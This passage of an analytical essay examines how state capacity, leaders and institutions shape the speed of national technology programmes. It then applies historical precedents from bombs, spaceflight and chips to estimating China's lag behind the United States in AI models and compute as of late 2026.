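Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, rely less on opinion surveys and cover a longer period. They divide state capacity into the abilities to raise revenue, keep order by force and administer policy, and expect the three to support one another, according to the Quality of Government Institute's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*. They combine 21 indicators, listed in *The State Capacity Dataset*, with a statistical model that, like the World Bank's, treats capacity as a hidden quantity. The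 index covers 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, according to Our World in Data. It therefore includes the years of Korea's chip drive and China's bomb test, but not the current competition over AI and advanced chips.

The longest series comes from O'Reilly and Murphy's *An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018* (2022), and was later extended to 2021. It uses expert-coded data from the Varieties of Democracy project on taxation, control of territory, the rule of law and public goods that support markets. Because it counts the rule of law, the index will probably rate the Soviet Union below what its missile programme would suggest. Varieties of Democracy is also one of the World Bank's 35 sources, so agreement between this index and the World Bank's score is weaker evidence than it looks.

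O'Reilly and Murphy find that states with more warfare in their past tend to have more capacity. An earlier version of their paper, *A New Measure of State Capacity, 1789-2018* (2020), also links capacity to economic growth. If wars help build capacity, a peacetime score may understate what a government could do once it treated a technology race like a war.

### A regression on AI talent

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test on AI. Niu followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and measured each country's AI talent as the share of its workforce with AI skills or roles in LinkedIn's data. Niu measured state capacity with the Human Capital Index, the education and skills part of the United Nations' index of digital government. Capacity is lagged by one year, which leaves 80 country-years of data. The regression compares each country with itself over time,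 which removes permanent differences between countries, and it also removes a common time trend.

A rise in human capital was associated with more AI talent a year later. The coefficient was 0.492 with a standard error of 0.261, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 1.00, so the data are just compatible with no relationship. An interval that accounted for there being only ten countries would be wider. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the 80 rows contain less information than 80 independent observations would.

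Even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about state competence. The Human Capital Index measures how educated people are, which depends on government but is not the same as how well a government runs a programme. Niu reports no estimate of how digital public services, another component of capacity, affect talent, and the sample does not include China. The regression also removes permanent differences between countries, which are most of what people mean when they call competence a national trait.

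Niu also finds that, in the same ten countries, governments with more digitised services were less likely to have an AI failure recorded in a public database of incidents (a coefficient of −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498). These governments may have fewer failures, but Niu points out that an administration that hides its failures has the same clean record as one that has none. Outsiders face the same difficulty when they judge the competence of a secretive government's technology programmes.

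### The same government, different results

The argument for treating competence as a national trait is that every programme in a country draws on the same universities, civil service, courts and political system. Evidence from nuclear weapons programmes gives this argument some support, since a crude national index accounted for about a third of the variation in their efficiency.

Against this, programmes under the same government have had very different results. The Soviet Union was first into orbit while its chipmakers fell years behind, and China built a nuclear bomb ahead of schedule but struggled for decades with fighter engines. Technology explains some of the contrast, since an airliner or a chip factory is harder to finish than a satellite for almost everyone. But it cannot explain the difference between China's two chip projects of the 1990s, when Project 909 had a factory running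 in little more than half the time that Project 908 needed.

The sociologist Peter Evans combines the two views in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that a state succeeds when it has both autonomy and embeddedness. Autonomy means a professional civil service that recruits on merit, offers long careers and can refuse favours to business, without which officials end up serving the companies they deal with. Embeddedness means close, regular contact between those officials and the companies they are trying to develop, so that they know what the companies need. In Evans's account Korea came closest to having both, while India had capable officials who kept their distance from business.

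Autonomy in this sense is mostly a trait of the country, since one civil service staffs many programmes. Embeddedness varies by industry, since a ministry can know its chipmakers well and its aircraft makers hardly at all. Local officials' backing of the failed chip company Wuhan Hongxin might be an example of embeddedness without autonomy. Evans's three countries also differed in other ways, including the strength of their private companies, so his comparison cannot show how much autonomy and embeddedness each contributed.

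Another sociologist, Erin McDonnell, asks in *Patchwork Leviathan* (2017) how a few highly effective agencies survive inside a state where most offices work badly. Drawing mainly on fieldwork in Ghana, she argues that these agencies gather the scarce people who already work in a disciplined way, so that good habits become normal within the group. They also control their own hiring and shield their work from interference and delay elsewhere in the government. She finds similar agencies in Nigeria, Kenya, early twentieth-century China and the nineteenth-century United States.

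McDonnell chose agencies that had succeeded, so her work shows that competent agencies can exist in weak states, but not how often attempts to build them fail. It does suggest that a small group can protect itself from a weak state if it needs little from outside. A bomb or satellite project comes closer to meeting that condition than a chip industry, which needs hundreds of good suppliers that no agency head can shield. The country's general competence should therefore matter more in programmes that depend on the wider economy. That would fit the Soviet record, although the Soviet bomb and missile projects were enormous and had priority for the country's best people and materials.

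### Two terms instead of one

A forecaster who gives each country a single competence score assumes that all its programmes will perform alike. The simplest repair is to split the speed ratio in two:

speed ratio = country term × programme term

The country term is the ratio typical of that country's programmes. The programme term is how much faster or slower a particular programme goes than is typical for its country, with 1 as the middle value.

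Suppose a country's typical ratio is 0.8, and about two thirds of its programmes fall within a factor of 1.6 of that, between 0.5 and 1.28. For the 12-year gap between China's 2025 EUV prototype and commercial production, a ratio of 0.8 gives a single date, 2040. Including the variation between programmes gives a two-thirds range of 2034 to 2049. The single date looks more precise only because it leaves out the uncertainty about the programme.

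The split matters even more when a government backs several projects at once. Suppose it funds five, each with a 30% chance of success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the country's general competence decides everything, all five succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 30%. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the odds for each project and how much of the uncertainty the projects share. Funding rival projects protects a government against failure much better if programme terms dominate than if the country term does. If the country term dominates, a forecaster who is wrong about China's lithography is probably wrong about its AI chips in the same direction.

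### Finding out which is larger

Researchers can estimate the country share, which is the variance of the country terms divided by the combined variance of the country and programme terms. One programme's record is a good guide to the next in the same country if this share is near 1, and almost no guide if it is near 0.

The eight aerospace programmes with slippage figures allow a crude first comparison. Five were Chinese (the satellite, the crewed flight, the DF-5 missile, the C919 and the C909) and three were American (Apollo, Artemis and the Boeing 787). The geometric mean slippage is 1.6 for China and 1.4 for the United States, and the Chinese figures range from 1.0 to 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, nationality accounts for about 4% of the variation among the eight, and whether the programme was building a spacecraft or missile rather than an airliner accounts for about 42%. Leaving out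 Boeing, a private company, raises nationality's share to 11%.

These eight cases are too few to be strong evidence. Artemis hasn't landed yet, so its slippage could still grow, and easy targets make a government look more competent than it is. The nuclear figure of about a third is a better guide, though it covers one technology across 17 countries and errors in a crude index would tend to lower it. Neither number supports treating national competence as the main thing to forecast.

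A proper test would cover several technologies in each country and, where possible, rival programmes for the same technology, as with China's two chip projects. It would include cancelled programmes and score speed against the front-runner instead of the government's own plan. Even then, with 20 countries, three programmes in each and a true country share of 0.3, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.15. Researchers could still rule out a share of 0.8, which is roughly what a forecaster assumes by giving each government one score.

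## Do leaders or institutions better predict acceleration?

If a country's general competence explains only part of how fast its programmes go, its leaders may explain some of the rest. *AI 2027* assumes they do, since its Chinese mobilisation begins when one leader changes his mind. The opposing view is that any leader would get much the same result, because each works through the same civil service, companies and rules.

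Leaders matter if the speed ratio changes a lot when a different person takes over an office with the same ministries, budget and engineers. Institutions matter if the ratio changes only when the rules and organisations around the office change. The answer may differ between offices, because a political leader decides whether to start a programme, how much to spend and whom to appoint, while a programme head chooses designs, hires engineers and settles disputes between teams.

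Nobody has tested this on a large sample of technology programmes. Most of the statistical work uses economic growth, because the data cover most countries and years. A leader should find it harder to influence a whole economy than a single project, so these studies may understate leaders' effect on a programme.

### Deaths in office

Comparing growth under different political leaders is misleading because the economy also affects who stays in power. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data. For each, they compared growth in income per head in the five years before the year of death with growth in the five years after it.

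Jones and Olken found that the variance of changes in growth was 31% larger around a leader's death than at other times in the same country. If leaders were interchangeable, it would be no larger. The probability of seeing such a pattern by chance was under 2% in one of their tests and just under 6% in another, and the effect disappeared when they pretended that each death had happened five years earlier. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make a country about 16% richer after ten years.

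The effect of leaders on growth came from autocracies. Growth shifted markedly after the deaths of 29 autocrats but changed no more than usual after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among autocrats alone, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation better leader rose to 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strong for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the 15 who had them. A ruling party may restrain its leader, as Hymans argued about Mao. But these groups are very small, and China's growth rose from an average of 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% after his death, even though he led a ruling party.

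Growth was no more likely to improve than to worsen after a leader's death, which makes the finding less useful for forecasting. The average change was −0.1 points, and neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. Jones and Olken also examined which policies changed. Inflation shifted after autocrats died, but they found no strong evidence of changes in government spending, which is closer to what a technology programme needs.

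### Telling a good leader from a lucky one

Leaders can affect growth even if no one can tell which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much 646 leaders contributed to growth, using leaders who had held office for at least three years between 1951 and 2014. After removing the growth that each region shared in a given year, it compared each leader with others from the same country. It could not distinguish the contributions of 602 leaders (93%) from zero. One of them was Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom. He ranked 186th because Chinese growth swung widely from year to year and was also high under most other Chinese leaders.

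Easterly and Pennings simulated leaders whose true effects on growth they knew, and found that average growth during a leader's time in office was a very poor guide to those effects. Estimates based on average growth had a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for assuming that all leaders were equally good and 1.3 for the best available method.

The reason is noise. If s is the spread of true leader quality, n is the random variation in growth from year to year, and T is the number of years in office, then the share of a leader's record that reflects the leader is roughly

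signal share = s² ÷ (s² + n²/T)

Easterly and Pennings put s at 1.33 points and n at 4.58. With these values, the signal share is about 30% after five years in office and 63% after 20. The formula leaves out lasting differences between countries, which would lower both shares. The last row of the table shows how long a leader must serve, by this formula, before signal and noise are equal.

| | Autocracies | Democracies |
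|---|---|---|
| Gain from a leader one standard deviation better (Jones and Olken) | 2.1 points a year | None detected |
| Spread of leader quality (Easterly and Pennings) | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |
| Random variation in yearly growth (Easterly and Pennings) | 5.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Years in office until the record is half signal | About 14 | About 6 |

Easterly and Pennings find autocrats harder to judge than democratic leaders. Their results also weaken the claim that autocrats matter more, since the gap between 1.35 and 1.04 could be due to chance. They count countries that later became democratic as autocracies, which may understate the difference between the two groups. The published version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), revises the method and still finds that few leaders stand out.

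The results for some of the 44 leaders who stand out are doubtful. Four prime ministers who governed Japan between 1952 and 1972 are on the positive list, and Junichiro Koizumi, who governed from 2001, is on the negative one. The method probably attributes Japan's rapid catch-up in those decades, and its slower growth by 2001, to whoever was in office. The same doubt applies to Park Chung Hee, who ran South Korea during its heavy-industry drive and is on the positive list with 1.8 points a year.

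Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, account for this kind of drift by first measuring how much of the variation in growth lines up with who was in office. They then shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping every term at its true length, and measure again. If a country had leaders for four, ten and six years, a shuffle might put the ten-year term first, so that the invented terms cut across the real ones. A slow national boom fits the shuffled terms about as well as the real ones, but a real leader effect fits the real terms better. After many shuffles, the share that fit better than the real history estimates how often luck alone would produce a fit that good.

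Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that national leaders affect growth, and more so in autocracies. American governors affected crime and state budgets but not prosperity, and mayors had no detectable influence. Berry and Fowler can't say which leaders were good, but their results support Jones and Olken's findings, using a different method and many more leaders.

### The case for institutions

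The best-known evidence for institutions comes from *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. Rich countries can afford better courts and officials, so wealth might cause good institutions as well as the reverse. To isolate the effect of institutions, the three economists looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and had no other link to income today. They chose the death rates of European settlers.

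Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, Europeans set up small regimes to extract gold, crops or labour. Where newcomers survived, they settled and demanded property rights like those at home. These institutions lasted after the empires ended. Acemoglu and his colleagues compared 64 former colonies using a 0-to-10 score for how safe investors' property was from seizure by the state. They used the old death rates to isolate the part of the score that modern wealth could not have caused. One extra point was associated with income per head about 2.5 times as high.

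David Albouy objected in 2012 that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from their own territory. For the other 36, the researchers had assigned rates from places they thought similar. The rates also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died much more often. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that their result survived reasonable corrections to the data, and economists still disagree about how strong it is.

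Edward Glaeser and three colleagues raised a more relevant objection in 2004. Settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so the old settler death rates may partly reflect the effect of skills. Scores for the safety of property also measure what a government does, not the limits on what it can do. A dictator who chooses to leave investors alone earns a high score, which his successor can lose. Some of the apparent effect of institutions may therefore be the effect of leaders. Glaeser and his colleagues give China as an example, and Easterly and Pennings quote their remark that there was "nothing pre-destined" about Deng succeeding Mao.

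Even if Acemoglu and his colleagues are right, they explain why some countries are rich after two centuries, not why a country's growth accelerates in a particular decade. Jones and Olken point out that a country's growth in one decade is often a poor predictor of its growth in the next. Institutions usually change too slowly to explain this, so leaders may be part of the explanation, along with luck, wars and prices.

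### People and organisations in the same data

A fairer comparison would measure people and organisations in the same setting. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, did this for 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. The goods were standard items, such as medicines, so competent buyers were those who paid less for the same item. Officials in the data worked with about five organisations each, and organisations with about five officials each. If a hospital's prices fall when a new official takes over its purchasing, and rise at the hospital she left, the official probably caused both changes.

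Officials and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, measured by standard deviation, and each contributed about half. Their combined share of the variance, the more usual measure, is about 15%. Even so, Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of officials and organisations to the 75th percentile would save Russia about $10 billion a year.

They also found that a policy's effect depended on who carried it out. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic producers by paying suppliers of foreign goods only 85% of their winning bid. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers ran the purchases and by 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. A forecaster therefore cannot simply add the effect of a government's rules to the effect of its officials' skill.

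This study is the best evidence that individuals matter inside a state, but only for routine work. Every buyer followed the same federal law, so the study compares organisations within one country and doesn't measure the effect of national institutions.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) compares rulers and national institutions directly. It covers 339 European monarchs from 13 states between about 1000 and 1800, using ability grades that the historian Frederick Adams Woods drew up a century ago. Woods may have graded kings partly by how their reigns turned out, so the paper uses inbreeding, which lowered ability and which royal families did not know was harmful. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as a child of siblings because his ancestors had married relatives for generations.

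On average, a monarch one standard deviation more able left a state with 16% more land and 14% more people in its towns. Ability made almost no difference, however, where parliaments or other bodies had substantially limited the crown's power before the reign began. In England, the link between a monarch's ability and the state's success was strong before 1600 but disappeared afterwards, as parliament gained power. The test for this difference between constrained and unconstrained monarchs is weaker than the main test, because inbreeding predicts ability less reliably once the sample is split by type of institution. The result is still consistent with the evidence on autocrats, which comes from a different period.

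### Programme heads

There is much less systematic research on programme heads. Berry and Fowler's work on other leaders gives some idea of how widely their influence might vary. They found little evidence that chief executives affect company performance, but in *How Much Do Coaches Matter* they estimate that coaches explain about 20–30% of the variation in a sports team's success. A coach has one clear goal and controls the team directly, while a chief executive has many goals and works through layers of managers. *Leadership and Organizations* (Alston, Alston and Mueller, 2021) suggests that such differences arise because organisations with a narrow purpose concentrate decisions in fewer hands. A project to build a bomb or reach the Moon is probably more like a sports team than a conglomerate.

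Histories of famous projects give the programme head much more than 30% of the credit, partly because historians write about projects that worked. Suppose 100 programmes each have a 20% chance of success, and 60 of them have a domineering head who ignores normal procedure. Twelve of the 20 successes will have a domineering head, and so will 48 of the failures. Few people write books about the failures, so a reader of biographies of the 20 successful heads would conclude that great projects usually need such a person, even though the trait makes no difference in this example.

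The method that Best and colleagues used on Russian officials suggests a better approach: comparing one programme under two leaders, or one leader in two programmes. Leslie Groves, the US Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took over the American bomb project in September 1942. Within days he had bought the Tennessee site for the uranium plants, a purchase his predecessor had put off all summer, and secured top priority for scarce materials. The first test came 34 months later. Groves clearly saved some months, but he also had the resources of the world's largest economy and a government willing to pay for several production methods at once.

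Lavrenty Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, ran the Soviet bomb project from August 1945 and had a bomb in four years. Hussein Kamel took over Iraq's bomb project in 1987. Like Beria, he had a dictator's trust, security services at his command and impossible deadlines, but his project achieved almost nothing. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, heavy industry and a detailed description of the American bomb from its spies. Iraq had none of these on a comparable scale. If the two men managed in similar ways, most of the difference in results came from the expertise and resources available to them.

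Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet rocket programme through Sputnik and the first human spaceflight, died during surgery in January 1966. His death resembles those that Jones and Olken studied, and the Moon rocket he had been building failed under his successor, Vasily Mishin. But several of the rocket's problems dated from Korolev's time. He had quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, and had turned to a jet engine maker with little experience of rockets. The Soviet leadership had also approved a Moon landing three years after Kennedy set the American goal. Korolev might have done better than Mishin, but he would have faced the same problems, some of which he had caused.

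Liang Mong Song worked for the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung before he became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017. In a letter of December 2020, he wrote that his team had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, which usually takes ten. But SMIC stayed about four years behind TSMC. Keeping pace was still an achievement, since the contract chipmakers GlobalFoundries and UMC both gave up on 7 nm in 2018. They had to make a profit, whereas SMIC had state support, so Liang's skill and Beijing's money probably both mattered.

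Chiang Shang-yi ran research at TSMC during its rise and later became chief executive of Wuhan Hongxin, a Chinese company that ran out of money before it made a chip. A gifted leader could not rescue a company with no working factory and backers who could not pay.

### Who starts, and who sets the pace

A common compromise between the two views is that institutions set a country's usual speed and limit the damage a leader can do, while leaders mostly decide whether and when to start. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

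The claim that limits on leaders' power reduce their influence has the strongest support. Constrained monarchs mattered little, democratic leaders' deaths did not change growth, and national leaders matter more in autocracies by Berry and Fowler's test. Bomb projects also failed more often in states with low scores for government capacity. But Jones and Olken note that a democracy might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe and might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew's successful ones in Singapore. A country with few checks on its leader should therefore have a wider spread of outcomes, but not necessarily slower average growth.

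The idea that institutions set a usual speed has weaker support, because national traits explained a third or less of the differences between nuclear and aerospace programmes. Evans's concept of embedded autonomy provides a plausible mechanism but little proof.

The claim about starting fits the early bomb projects, where late decisions caused much of the lag and only a political leader could make those decisions. But a leader's power to decide doesn't show that a different leader would have decided differently. Four of the ten successful bomb projects, those of Britain, France, India and Pakistan, began within two years of a new head of government taking office, though France changed prime ministers so often in the 1950s that almost any start date would have fallen within two years of a change.

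Outside events explain the timing of these decisions at least as well as leaders do. Stalin launched his full programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and Pakistan began months after losing a war to India. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, died in May 1964, and China tested its first bomb that October. India made its decision within weeks of the test, so the effect of the new leader can't be separated from the effect of the new threat. Leaders probably choose the year, but within a period set by outside events.

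Easterly and Pennings's estimates also show why the factor that explains more can predict less. By their figures, differences between leaders account for about 41% of the variation in average growth over a ten-year term, lasting differences between countries in the same region for about 10%, and luck for the remaining 49%. But before a new leader takes office, a forecaster knows almost nothing about that leader's effect on growth, and can already estimate much of the country difference from growth in earlier decades.

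Institutions are therefore the better predictor of acceleration, although a weak one. Leaders probably explain more in hindsight, at least in autocracies. A scenario built around one brilliant or disastrous leader may be realistic, but a forecaster has no good way of knowing that it is the likely one.

### What a forecaster can know beforehand

Institutions usually change slowly, so forecasters can assess them years ahead. Anyone can find out whether a parliament, court or party committee can overrule a country's leader, whether officials get their jobs on merit, and whether past programmes survived a change of government. These facts are more useful for estimating the range of likely outcomes than the most likely date.

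Education is one of the few qualities of a leader that we can observe before seeing results. Berry and Fowler describe work by Timothy Besley and colleagues, who found that growth tended to rise when a more educated leader replaced a less educated one, and to fall in the opposite case. Most other qualities show up only in results, and it takes about 14 years for average growth under an autocrat to reflect the leader as much as luck. The reported growth may also be false. Easterly and Pennings cite a comparison of official figures with countries' night-time brightness, which found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth.

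When an autocracy is about to change leaders, a forecaster should widen the range of the growth forecast but keep its midpoint. If successive leaders are independent draws, as both sets of estimates assume, the typical gap between one autocrat and the next is 1.4 times the spread of leader quality, or about 1.9 percentage points of growth a year by Easterly and Pennings's figures and 3.0 by Jones and Olken's, in either direction.

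Programme heads can be even harder to assess, because a secret project may not name them. When the name is public, as with Liang, a forecaster can at least check how the person performed at an earlier organisation and how much of its success came with them.

Even the choice of the next leader can be a surprise. In April 1976 the Chinese Communist Party stripped Deng Xiaoping of all his posts. Mao died that September, and by the end of 1978 Deng was running the country.

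## How far do these precedents apply to AI?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to apply lags like these to AI. In a table of technology races, he estimated the time between the first country's success and the next one's for six military or prestige technologies.

| Technology | Lag of the nearest follower |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
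| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

Bostrom compared these lags with the possible length of a "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The lags are longer than a takeoff of days or weeks and shorter than one of decades. He inferred that in a fast takeoff the front-runner would probably finish before anyone else began, and might gain enough power to dominate the world. In a slow takeoff, several projects would advance side by side. A takeoff lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome.

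Some of the lags depend on the choice of milestone. The lag for human spaceflight is one month if an American flight that reached space but not orbit counts, and ten months if the milestone is the first American in orbit. The table also records only the fastest follower, which in all six cases was the other superpower. Its lags are therefore a poor guide to how long a particular country, chosen in advance, would take to catch up. China tested an atomic bomb 19 years after the front-runner and put a person in orbit 42 years after.

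Bostrom thought mathematics and software might be closer precedents for AI than missiles are. His example was public-key encryption, which British government cryptographers worked out in secret several years before academics published it in the late 1970s. He noted that software lags are harder to measure because companies release programs in stages and rival products do different things. Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI poses the same difficulty.

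### The lag in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Government testers get similar figures. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests on Chinese models. In April 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a Chinese model released in June 2026 comparable to an American one six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking ability in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese. In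 July it put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a Chinese model released in October with an American one released in June.

Rankings by score give a less stable picture. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model was four points behind the best American one in January and 18 points behind on 8 December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, so an American company's closest follower is usually another American company. Part of the change came from the index itself, which now gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out on its own (the two groups overlap). But the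 gap grew by six of those 14 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the lag could reach nine months.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. A gap of a few per cent can correspond to a lag of many months. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, yet CAISI put the Chinese model eight months behind overall.

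### How to count the months

Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a follower's score rarely equals that of any earlier front-runner. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway. In an invented example, the American front-runner releases a model that scores 60 in January and one that scores 70 in July, and a Chinese follower releases one that scores 65 in October. The lag is nine months if counted from the American model just below it and three months if counted from the one just above. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 65 in April, which gives a lag of six months.

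For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In the example, this gives a lag of three months in October, which then grows every day until a better Chinese model appears. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind closed ones. Epoch AI says the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so eight points should equal about seven months. Its way of measuring lag helps to explain why it found four months instead.

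CAISI borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then compares the trends in ability of American and Chinese models. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

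These lags also give a rough speed ratio. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came 14 months after it, by Epoch AI's count, and the first to match GPT-5 came eight months after it, by CAISI's. American companies took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Chinese companies took 23 months for the same advance, a ratio of about 1.3. That is much higher than the ratio for the Soviet bomb project (0.75) or SMIC's recent progress in chips (0.5 at best), though it mixes two methods of measurement. Most of the gain came early, and the lag has since mostly stayed between four and nine months, which implies a ratio close to 1 over that period.

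### What distorts the count

**Benchmarks.** Public tests usually understate a model's lag, because companies can train for them and the best models already score near the maximum. CAISI found GLM-5.2 within two percentage points of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a public science test and slightly ahead on a public mathematics test. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

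The reception of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a British and American government study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 significantly below the frontier at hacking.

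**Distillation.** The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain this unevenness. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A distilled model can look close to its teacher on one test and far behind on another. The smallest model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 84% on one mathematics test, where R1 scored 97%, but 29% on a harder one, where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives these scores, guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

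Distillation also makes the follower's progress depend on the front-runner's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and a co-author with the username tilmanr divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. If American companies paused, much of the second part would stop growing, so it could take China more than seven months to close a seven-month lag.

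**Unreleased models.** Testers can usually compare only released models. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the public lag at under two months, comparing Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It estimates that the true lag is about six months just from counting Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic already had in February. If American companies held their best models back for longer, the public lag would shrink without any Chinese progress, much as academics in 1976 did not know they were behind British intelligence.

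### Compute and money

China is much further behind the United States in compute than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute has grown at the same rate, China now has as much as the United States had about 26 months ago. Its models are about seven months behind, and better methods and copying seem to account for most of the difference.

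The AI Futures Project assumed that China had 15% of the world's compute. If China had 10%, and its largest project still held 67% of that, the project would have 6.7% of world compute. China would have to put every chip into one project to reach the forecast's 10%. The lower estimate of China's share could miss some smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

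American companies also spend far more. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, about six times the size of the third phase of China's Big Fund. That phase is meant to last for years and pays for chips, not models.

### What speeds a follower up and what slows it down

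The precedents are a better guide to some parts of AI development than to others.

| Factor | Effect on the follower | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Faster | American chip licences to Japan and Korea | Free to everyone, including the front-runner |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Faster | Soviet copying of American chips | Can start as soon as the new product goes on sale |
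| Staff movement | Faster | Korean engineers returning from the US | Goes in both directions |
| Theft of model weights | Faster | Soviet spying on the American bomb | The thief gets a working product |
| Private companies near the frontier | Faster | Samsung in memory chips | Many companies, already months behind and not years |
| Shortage of chips | Slower | Soviet and Chinese chipmakers under export controls | Older chips can do the same work less efficiently |
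| Fast-moving frontier | Slower | Memory chips in the 1970s | New models arrive every few months |
| AI that speeds up its owner's research | Slower | None | – |

AI methods spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several companies released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about code and science could make the race closer. But front-runners also read what followers publish, and Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can offset a tenfold gap in compute.

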